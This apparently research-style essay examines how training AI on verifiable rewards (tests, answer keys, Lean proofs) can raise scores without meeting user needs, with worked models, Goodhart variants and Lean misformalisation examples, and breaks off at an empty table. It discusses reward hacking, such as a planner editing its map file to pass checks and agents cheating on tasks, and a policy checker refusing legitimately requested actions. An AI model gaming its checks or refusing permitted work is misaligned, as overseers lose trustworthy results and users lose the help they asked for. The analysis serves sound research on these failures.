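# When AI is rewarded for verified correctness and not for what the user needs

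## What a check certifies and what a user needs

AI developers train many of their systems, and choose among finished outputs, using automatic checks for correctness, such as an answer key for a sum, a set of tests for code, or a proof checker for a theorem. This has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. But a check covers only what someone wrote into it, and the person who asked for the output usually wants more than that, or something slightly different. An output can therefore pass its check without meeting the user's need, which is what a person or community will do with the output, whether or not they ever wrote it down.

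A program can check a route planner's path from A to B by testing that the path has no gaps and ends at B. A path through someone's back garden would pass, and so would one with thousands of turns that no driver could remember. If the user typed in the wrong Springfield, a path to that Springfield would also pass.

The mathematician and Fields medalist Terence Tao gave a version of this picture in The Atlantic in February 2026. People who hike to a distant site leave trail markers and draw maps as they go, while a helicopter takes its passenger to the same site and leaves no trail. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tacit knowledge (what people know but cannot put into words), makes a related point about checking, which is that a machine may be able to follow a formal proof from end to end even though a person may not. The physicist Max Tegmark gave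 an older, related example in *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*. A passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes the request literally, and the passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit."

### What different checkers look at

A checker is a program or fixed procedure that accepts or rejects an output. Checkers vary widely in how much they examine the steps that led to the output.

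An answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the usual arrangement for mathematics problems: the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a rule compares it with the known result. A model that guesses correctly gets full marks, and so does one that makes two errors that cancel out.

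For programming problems, DeepSeek compiles the code and runs it against test cases, which check the program's behaviour on only a few inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that code that fails a valid test is almost certainly wrong, but code that passes every test may still be wrong on an untested input. The paper therefore distinguishes a solution's true correctness from the reward it gets from the tests, and treats the reward as an imperfect proxy that is much more reliable when a solution fails than when it passes.

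A proof assistant, the strictest of these checkers, is software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used example. The mathematician (or the AI) first writes the theorem in that language, and this version is called the formal statement. Lean then accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms and earlier steps, and the last step yields the formal statement. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how this lets people break a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. The route planner's program resembles a proof assistant more than an answer key because it tests the whole path for gaps. But it can't test whether the B on file is the intended one, or what the user hoped to get from the path.

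In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model makes attempts at a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted kinds of attempt more likely. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, attributes RLVR's later prominence to the success of the model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used two rule-based rewards. One was for accuracy and the other was for format, which meant putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The format reward is there partly to make checking easier. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a rule has to distinguish the final answer from the same number appearing midway through the reasoning.

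### Four ways to reach B and still fail

Someone may have written B down wrongly. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an example from Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. Many formal systems start them at 0, and then $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a solution. An AI working from a formal version that includes 0 could produce a certified proof that Fermat's last theorem is false. The proof assistant would correctly accept the proof, because the formal statement does follow from the axioms. Only a person who compares that statement with the theorem can catch the mistake, so formal checking reduces the need for human review but does not remove it.

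The path to a correct result may break a rule that nobody encoded. Tegmark's passenger reaches the correct airport but gets sick on the way, because people leave many of their preferences unstated when they consider them obvious, and nobody thinks to add "without making me sick" to a request for a lift. Writing down more of the rules helps, but a written rule only approximates what its author wanted, and it can also forbid things the author would have allowed. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports a case of this with AI agents that carry out travel, banking and office tasks under a written policy, with a program that refuses actions the policy forbids. The paper recommends that developers replay an untrained agent's runs through such a program before relying on it, and look for refusals of things the user had legitimately requested. The replay found such refusals on five tasks. Of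 71 training runs that had been counted as successful but in breach of policy, 26 were in fact refusals of this kind. The paper warns that a checkable reward is exact only about the conditions written into the program, which can differ from what their author meant.

A third possibility is that nobody else can follow the path. Chuma and colleagues call a path "walkable" if a person can repeat each step, change one and see what happens, and apply the method to a problem it was not made for. This requires much more than being able to inspect each line. To change a step sensibly, a reader has to know what the alternatives were and why the author rejected them, but a finished proof shows only the steps the author kept.

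Walkability comes in degrees, which Chuma and colleagues illustrate with game-playing machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored 200 million positions a second. No one could read through them all, but each step applied rules that people had written in human terms. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, kept a tree of the moves it had considered in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A person can walk through that tree, but the judgements attached to its branches came from neural networks and have no stated reasons. A large language model typically doesn't leave even a reliable record, because the reasoning it writes out may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

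Finally, the user may have wanted to learn by working out the solution. Even a clear solution can fail to meet this need, since a student who copies it out learns little. Klowden and Tao already see this in coursework, where students go straight to AI tools and get verifiable answers but develop less skill and intuition. Chuma and colleagues cite some experimental support, a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Those with assistance scored about 17 percent lower on a test of understanding, code reading and debugging, and were not significantly faster. But developers who asked the AI to explain concepts, or who worked to understand its code after generating it, learned what they would have learned without assistance.

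In research, the loss of the journey is harder to measure. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematicians produce human understanding. By that view, a theorem that enlightens nobody is at best half a product. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs. Experienced readers get a feel for an argument from the motivation and rules of thumb around its formal core, such as which part matters most and what else the method might solve. An AI trained only for formal correctness could leave all of that out and still prove the claim. Whether the loss matters depends on what one thinks mathematics is for, which mathematicians have not settled. On Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, Steven Strogatz wondered whether mathematics is about the journey and not the destination, and suggested that everyone may have to start asking.

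### Where the analogy stops

Some users need only the result. An engineer may need to know that a bound holds before relying on it, and a mathematician may need a routine lemma on the way to something else. An unreadable proof does these users almost no harm, provided that the formal statement is the one they meant. They are still fully exposed to a misstated goal and to violations of rules that nobody encoded. The four failures are therefore not equally general, since a misstated goal can hurt any user, while an unreadable proof hurts only those who want to use the proof itself.

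Klowden and Tao accept much of this. They expect mathematicians to hand tedious calculations to software, and to replace "the proof is left to the reader" with a call to a language model that supplies the missing argument. They also recall that the first large computer-assisted proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, were controversial because nobody could practically check them by hand. Mathematicians came to accept these proofs after developing new standards for trusting them, including code that others could rerun.

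The helicopter picture is also misleading because a real traveller dropped on a summit can look down and work out a trail. Mathematicians do something similar. In July 2026, an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, took only a brief calculation to verify but seemed miraculous. Tao then wrote a "digestion" of it, rebuilding the construction from simpler parts so that a reader could see where most of it came from. Chuma and colleagues conclude that a result may lack human understanding at first but need not stay that way. Understanding therefore comes later for some results and never for others, depending on whether anyone has the time and incentive to work it out.

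Outside formal mathematics, a goal also differs from a destination on a map, which exists before the trip and whose location everyone agrees on. People who commission software or research often discover what they wanted only after seeing a few attempts, so they can't specify the correct goal at the start.

### Why developers use checkable rewards anyway

A developer might therefore prefer to ask people whether each output met their needs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to verify the behaviour of robots, finds that human judges have the most direct access to what a task was meant to achieve, but that their verdicts are costly. Training can require such verdicts on a very large number of attempts.

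The cheaper substitute is a learned judge, typically a second model trained on examples of which answers people preferred. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which uses a learned judge to teach a model taste, from RLVR, which uses a program to teach it judgement. A program costs little to run and always returns the same verdict on the same output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, adds that people can read the rule and see what it rewards.

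The strongest argument for rule-based checks seems to be that programs are harder to fool. DeepSeek gave this reason in its 2024 report, calling such checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" and recommending them wherever possible. The worry is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in ways that leave the intended task undone or done worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured the difference during training on mathematics. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions, generated answers and had GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model, score them as a stand-in for the truth. All the reward signals agreed with GPT-4o at first. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from a small judge model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job diverged sharply from GPT-4o's scores, while the reward from the rule-based checker did not. GPT-4o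 is itself a learned judge, so its scores show what a better judge would say and not the truth, but both rewards were compared with the same scores.

Even a check that is "harder to fool" has limits. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Simple rules also reject good work, because a mathematical answer can be written in many equivalent ways and a rule may accept only some of them. *No Free Checker* credits rule-based verifiers with strong guarantees, but only where the test, and the measurements and assumptions behind it, represent the task.

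Because of that condition, even an exact check is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explicitly classes rule-based rewards as proxies, along with reward models and language-model judges. The proxy gap is the difference between how well an output scores on the proxy and how well it meets the user's need. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

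Mathematics is an example of how a measure can work for a long time and then stop working. A valid proof used to be decent evidence that its author had found something worth knowing. Klowden and Tao note that rigorous proofs took painstaking effort, so mathematicians spent that effort mostly on problems their community found interesting, without anyone having to enforce this. Machines can now produce proofs with little human effort, and Klowden and Tao foresee a possible flood of papers that are correct and new but contribute little to anyone's understanding. Chuma and colleagues describe a similar change for readers. When people had to read a proof to confirm it, some of them came to understand it along the way, but a proof assistant can confirm a proof without anyone reading it.

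## How training on a pass-or-fail check separates score from usefulness

Two simple mathematical models show how training on a pass-or-fail check can separate score from usefulness. In one, training makes the outputs more useful even as the gap between score and usefulness widens. In the other, training raises the score but destroys almost all of the usefulness, even though the checker looked excellent before training.

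Let $x$ be a task, such as getting from A to B, and let $y$ be an output, such as a route. The checker $V(x,y)$ equals 1 if it accepts the route and 0 if it rejects it. Usefulness $U(x,y)$ equals 1 if the user can drive the route and 0 if not. Usefulness actually comes in degrees, but two values are enough for now. A language model draws its outputs at random, so let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training produces $y$ for task $x$, and let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the starting model.

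The proxy gap of a single output is then $V(x,y)-U(x,y)$. It is 1 for an unusable route that passes and −1 for a good route that the checker rejects. Papers differ on the sign. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the proxy from the true reward, while *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does the reverse. Singha averages the absolute gap over everything a model does, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. No failing route in the examples below is usable, so nothing cancels, and a model's gap is its pass rate minus its rate of usable routes.

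### The objective and its optimum

RLVR, in its usual form, looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[V(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The first term is the pass rate. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained model matches the starting model and grows as the two diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) identifies this as the objective behind GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. It also notes that some recent projects drop the penalty because their developers think it hinders long chains of reasoning.

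*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible $\pi$. Fix the task, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The probabilities must sum to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=V(y)+\lambda-\beta.$$

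Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating shows that $\pi(y)$ is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{V(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every output. Choosing that factor so that the total comes to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{V(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=(1-p_0)+p_0\,e^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's pass rate. At the optimum, then, training multiplies the probability of every passing output by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the failing ones alone, and rescales.

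Since every passing output gets the same multiplier, the multiplier cancels when we ask what share of the passing outputs are useful:

$$\frac{\sum_{V=1,\,U=1}\pi_0(y)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}{\sum_{V=1}\pi_0(y)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}=\frac{\sum_{V=1,\,U=1}\pi_0(y)}{\sum_{V=1}\pi_0(y)}.$$

That share is exactly the same as before training. The model passes more often, but a passing output is no more likely to be useful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compression: a checker that reduces many features of an output to one number gives the same score to outputs that a person would judge very differently, so training on that number can't favor the ones a person would prefer.

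### A thousand routes

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 routes from the starting planner. Of these, 20 pass the check and are usable. Another 60 pass but run through gardens or take thousands of turns. The remaining 920 fail because they have a gap or don't end at B. Let $e^{1/\beta}=100$, so $\beta\approx0.22$.

| | Starting planner | Weight after multiplying | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
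| Passes, usable | 20 (2%) | 2,000 | 22% |
| Passes, unusable | 60 (6%) | 6,000 | 67% |
| Fails | 920 (92%) | 920 | 10% |

Training raises the pass rate from 8% to about 90% and the share of usable routes from 2% to about 22%. A user is now eleven times as likely to get a route they can drive, but the gap between score and usefulness has grown from 6 points to 67. A developer who watches only the pass rate will think the planner nearly always works, when three out of four accepted routes are unusable, the same proportion as before training.

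Lowering $\beta$ further doesn't fix this. The pass rate approaches 100%, while the share of usable routes approaches 25%. Dymetman calls the limiting distribution the filtered model, since you would get the same distribution by sampling from the starting model and discarding every failure. In this idealised setting, training only removes the need to generate and discard those failures.

If a fraction $q$ of passing outputs and a fraction $q'$ of failing outputs are useful, a model with pass rate $p$ has usefulness $pq+(1-p)q'$. This rises with $p$ whenever $q$ is larger than $q'$, as in the example, where $q$ is 25% and $q'$ is zero. If a checker rejected so much good work that failing outputs were useful more often than passing ones, usefulness would fall as the score rose, with or without the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions,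 that GRPO with 0/1 rewards converges to a pass rate above the starting model's. That guarantee extends to usefulness only where a condition such as $q > q'$ holds.

### When training moves whole strategies

The derivation treats every output as separately adjustable, but in a neural network, a change that makes one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) builds a theory of RLVR around this fact. Because an exact solution almost never recurs during training, the paper groups solutions into strategies, which are sets that an update tends to strengthen or weaken together. These strategies roughly correspond to what a person would call methods. Among correct answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to MATH-500 benchmark problems, two solutions by the same method were much more strongly linked in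 this sense than two by different methods, whose links were weak or even negative.

Suppose the planner has two strategies. With strategy A, it keeps to public roads. It often gets lost, so only 40% of its routes pass, but every route that passes is usable. With strategy B, it cuts straight across whatever lies in the way. These routes pass 95% of the time but are never usable. Training doesn't penalize the planner for moving away from the starting model, and it can change only how often the planner uses each strategy.

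A convenient method to analyse is natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning for which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the update in closed form. For a task with a single choice, the update reduces to

$$\pi_{t+1}(s)=\frac{\pi_t(s)\,e^{\eta R(s)}}{Z_t},$$

where $s$ is a strategy, $R(s)$ is its pass rate, $\eta$ is the step size and $Z_t$ rescales the total to 1. Dividing the equation for B by the equation for A and taking logarithms gives

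$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(B)}{\pi_{t+1}(A)}=\log\frac{\pi_t(B)}{\pi_t(A)}+\eta\,(0.95-0.40).$$

The log-odds of B against A therefore grow by $0.55\eta$ at every update. Suppose the planner starts by using B once for every 99 uses of A. Reversing this ratio requires the log-odds to rise by about 9.2, which takes roughly 167 updates at a step size of 0.1. Over those updates, the pass rate rises from 0.41 to 0.94, while usefulness falls from 0.396 to 0.004. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that a finite update of this kind never reduces a probability to zero. Strategy A therefore remains possible, but a user would rarely see it.

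This case is worrying because the checker looks so good before training. Among the starting planner's routes, about 98% of those that pass are usable, and none of those that fail are. Across these routes, the correlation between passing and being usable is about 0.98. An audit at that point would find almost nothing wrong because B is still so rare.

### Which conditions separate the two outcomes

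The penalty is not the main reason the two examples differ, although only the 1,000-route example has one. When natural policy gradient is applied to individual routes without a penalty, $t$ updates multiply each passing route's weight by $e^{\eta t}$. This is the formula for the penalised optimum, with $\eta t$ in place of $1/\beta$. If training could adjust the two-strategy planner's routes one at a time, a multiplier of 100 would make 96% of its routes usable, so the same planner and checker can end up at either 96% or 0.4% usable.

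If training can make the passing A routes more likely without doing the same for the failing ones, A's low pass rate does no lasting harm. If it can only make A as a whole more or less likely, it favours whichever strategy passes more often, and usefulness falls when that strategy is the less useful one. Real training presumably lies somewhere in between, since a model can also get better at carrying out a strategy. A planner that learned to stop getting lost on public roads would raise A's pass rate, and if that rate overtook B's early enough, training would favour A instead.

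The penalty still limits the shift towards B, but how much depends on $\beta$. With the same $\beta$ as in the 1,000-route example, the strategy-level optimum multiplies the odds of B against A by $100^{0.55}$, or about 12.6. B then rises from 1% to 11% of routes, and usefulness falls modestly, from 0.396 to about 0.355. If $\beta$ is lowered to about 0.06, however, the penalised optimum favours B by 99 to 1. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed KL penalty, the optimum puts nearly all of its probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between it and the runner-up is large enough relative to $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to concentrate to maximising expected reward, with a KL penalty only counteracting it.

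Without any penalty, the objective scores all passing outputs equally. Dymetman observes that every distribution made up entirely of passing outputs gets a perfect score. A planner that always returns the same garden route gets the same score as one that always returns a good route. The share of useful outputs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the starting point and the details of the training method.

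Even with a penalty, a model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman shows this with an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 possible strings of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, and the checker accepts the nine whose first and last symbols match. The trained model conditions each symbol only on the previous one, so it can't make the third depend on the first. With a small $\beta$ (0.1), the optimised model put 97% of its probability on a single string of three identical symbols and almost none on six valid strings that together account for about 49% of the filtered distribution. Other models of the same restricted kind came much closer to the filtered distribution, but they passed less often and so scored lower on the objective. The objective doesn't measure usefulness, so the useful outputs could equally have been among those six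 strings or among the ones the model kept producing.

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell abruptly during training in two model families under five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They attribute the fall to the loss of alternative strategies. This is good evidence that one strategy can take over, but they measured accuracy on benchmark problems, so it does not show that the strategy that takes over tends to be the one users like least.

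*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the same competition with correctness as the goal. It uses Youden's index $J$, the rate at which a checker accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. When $J$ is positive, bad kinds of solution die out, and when it is negative they take over. Treating A as the good kind and B as the bad kind gives $J=0.40-0.95=-0.55$.

For ordinary correctness, $J$ is probably positive most of the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, examined training with test suites that let some wrong programs through. It found that the share of false passes did not grow in any of three model families, as the theory predicts for a checker that is too lenient but still separates right from wrong on average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), however, reports that a checker that makes systematic mistakes can delay training, cause it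 to plateau, or cause it to collapse.

But $J$ depends on what counts as good. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a developer who cares about valid reasoning should count a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive, but one who cares only about the answer should not. A checker could therefore have a $J$ close to 1 for correct answers and a negative $J$ for something else the user needs. The reassuring results above are about $J$ for correct answers, and I know of no reason why they should carry over to $J$ for other things the user needs.

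### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however training proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They consider a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. (This $J$ is unrelated to Youden's.) The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

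$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities one can nudge slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither is trivial (giving every policy the same value), they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't rise in the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other, and an open set leaves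 room to move that way.

The set of all policies meets the theorem's condition, and so does the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best. The theorem therefore still applies when a proxy is used only to compare near-best policies. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

The paper's abstract and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) both state the result as "one of the two rewards must be constant." This leaves out the case where the two rewards are equivalent, which is the important one for proof checkers.

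For a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

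The route planner's $V$ and $U$ are hackable on the set of all policies. A planner that returns a usable route half the time and fails the check otherwise scores 0.5 on both, while one that always returns a garden route scores 1 on the check and 0 on usefulness. Yet in the 1,000-route example, training multiplied the number of usable routes by eleven. The theorem establishes that some change of policy raises $V$ and lowers $U$, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

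Another reason not to apply the theorem directly to language models is that the policies a network can reach may form a thin slice that contains no open set, because the network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues give examples of such infinite sets that allow an unhackable proxy and examples that don't, and leave the general question open.

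*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition rules out nearly every proxy people would use, and proposes a different definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking then occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the starting planner is the reference, the 1,000-route planner is not hacking (22% usable against 2%), but the two-strategy planner is, because it ends far below where it began. This definition seems closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but a planner can avoid the label even when three quarters of its accepted routes are unusable.

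### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can fail, but their theorem doesn't distinguish between the ways it can fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of these ways, and driving has examples of each.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as $M=G+\text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measure and $G$ is the goal. Selecting for high $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for high noise. If the check accepts any route with an estimated driving time under 20 minutes, some routes that take 25 will pass because their estimates were too low. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest to handle, because someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

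In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Among the routes people normally drive, shorter ones are usually easier, but the shortest of a million candidates may have thousands of turns through alleys. This failure is harder to predict because all the data from ordinary routes supported the measure. The two-strategy planner is an example. Passing the check was a good indicator of usability as long as strategy B was rare.

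Causal Goodhart happens when someone tries to improve a measure and assumes the goal will improve with it. A developer might notice that usable routes nearly always have a street name at every turn, because the planner tends to produce both in well-mapped areas. If the developer then requires street names, the planner attaches the name of the nearest street to every step, including steps through gardens, and the names no longer indicate that a route is usable.

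Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, a shop owner who knows how the check works could edit a public map so that routes past the shop pass more easily. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cobra effects, named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In a cobra effect, the person in charge creates the problem by offering the reward. This variant is the closest to RLVR. If a planner earns reward for each accepted route and can edit the map file, it may learn to close a gap by drawing in a road.

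The damage any of these does also depends on how bad the worst outputs are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails favour the strong form. Scoring usefulness as 0 or 1 hides how bad a failure is. A driver sent through a garden has to apologise, but a route over an unguarded railway crossing could kill someone, and a handful of such routes could outweigh many good ones.

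### Whether a sound proof checker closes the gap

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the alignment problem as a gap between the true objective and the proxy, and singles out mathematics as a field where that gap can close completely. If a user wants a proof of one exactly specified theorem, and the checker is sound (it accepts only valid proofs), then the checker tests for exactly what the user wants.

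The algebra supports Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's claim, which is about a precisely stated theorem. If the user needs only a valid proof, soundness means that every accepted output is useful, so a pass rate near 100% forces usefulness near 100% too, whichever strategy wins. If the checker also accepts every valid proof, $U$ and $V$ are the same function, which is the equivalent case that Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that this doesn't make every reward used in mathematical training perfectly aligned.

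Belenky and colleagues trace the gap between score and usefulness back to the writing of the prompt, which they describe as a "lossy projection" of the user's intent. The system optimises for the prompt, so it misses whatever the user assumed or ruled out without writing it down. They apply Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law to such requests. A user who asks for fast code may get code that is fast but impossible to maintain, and one who asks for maximum test coverage may get tests that run every line but don't check that the results are correct. On this view the prompt is itself a proxy, and even a perfect check against it can't recover the parts of the user's intent that it left out.

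Their experiments concern cheating by AI agents on command-line tasks, so only argument supports extending their findings to mathematics, but the extension is small. A formal statement is also a written request that may not express the theorem its author had in mind. Even when it does, the user may need a proof that people can read. Wang and colleagues make the related criticism that RLVR rewards final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. This criticism applies much less to training with a proof assistant, which checks every step.

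I don't think the two positions conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fix $U$ as "this is a valid proof of this statement", while Belenky and colleagues let $U$ be whatever the user had in mind. The first definition suits an engineer who needs only the result and has the right formal statement, so there is no gap. The second suits a mathematician who hopes to reuse the method, and here a valid proof can still leave a gap. Calling the request "lossy", as the reply does, doesn't establish how big the gap is, because a request can lose much of the user's intent without losing anything that matters to the result.

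As in the two-strategy example, suppose a model can write proofs in a style people can follow or in one they can't, and the second style passes the proof assistant more often. A training method that makes whole styles more or less likely would then favour the unreadable one, even though the proof assistant accepted only valid proofs.

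## Proofs of the wrong statement

Before a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof, a person or a program has to translate the mathematician's original sentence into a formal statement. Lean does not check this translation. If the translation changes the meaning, the result is a misformalisation, and a valid proof of it may not answer the original question.

People used to do this translation by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI systems can now read a paper and write the Lean, a process called autoformalisation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem for which its system had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so a human reviewer has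 to concentrate on the statement of the theorem.

### Small slips that make hard questions easy

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input of the right type. A textbook can leave 1/0 undefined, and can do the same for 3 − 5 in the natural numbers. In Lean, both equal 0 by convention. This creates no contradiction, because the library's theorems about division and subtraction include the conditions they need. But a formula in Lean can mean something different from the same formula in a textbook.

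As described earlier, the formal version of Fermat's last theorem is false if the variables may be 0. Suppose someone remembers to make $a$, $b$ and $c$ positive, but moves everything to one side and writes $a^n+b^n-c^n\neq 0$. On paper this is the same theorem. In Lean's natural numbers, though, $1^3+1^3-2^3$ is $2-8$, which equals 0, so the formal statement is false.

Division causes similar trouble. The equation $1/a^n+1/b^n=1/c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers exactly when Fermat's equation does, so a textbook could state the theorem in this form without adding that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are nonzero, since the fractions make no sense otherwise. But Lean defines $1/0$ as $0$, so $a=0$ and $b=c=1$ is a solution there, because $0+1=1$.

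Lean also rounds down when it divides natural numbers. The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every $n\geq 2$ there are positive integers with $4/n=1/x+1/y+1/z$. If the formal statement doesn't specify rational numbers, then $4/n$ is 0 for every $n$ above 4, and $1/2$ is also 0. Setting $x=y=z=2$ therefore satisfies the equation in all of those cases, and the remaining three take a few seconds by hand.

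Contradictory hypotheses are worse, since they make every conclusion provable. Lean will accept a proof that if $p$ is an even prime greater than 2, then the Riemann hypothesis holds. It will also accept a proof, from the same assumption, that the Riemann hypothesis fails. No such $p$ exists, so neither theorem helps settle the Riemann hypothesis.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal problem statements run by Google DeepMind and outside contributors. It records a more natural example, one that could be written by accident. A contributor defined a polynomial "with odd coefficients" as one whose coefficient of $x^i$ is odd for every natural number $i$. But all coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any statement beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would then have been true, whatever came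 next.

Another definition in the collection concerned groups of polynomial growth. The growth function of a group usually counts the elements you can reach in at most $n$ steps, and the definition required this count to be at most $C\,n^d$ for some constants $C$ and $d$ and every natural number $n$. At $n=0$ the count is 1, but the bound is 0 unless $d=0$. So $d$ must be 0, which means the count never exceeds $C$ and the group is finite. Under this definition, Gromov's theorem, a deep result from 1981 about the structure of groups of polynomial growth, is immediate because it covers only finite groups. The corrected definition requires the bound only for $n>0$.

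Some of these slips make a statement false, and others make it too easy to prove. Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement, and a prover may well return a disproof that prompts someone to recheck the wording. If the statement is too easy, Lean accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong.

### How common misformalisation is

Contributors to the Formal Conjectures collection have fixed 291 misformalisations so far. Nearly half were ordinary translation mistakes, and about a third came from the way Lean handles numbers and operations.

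| What went wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|
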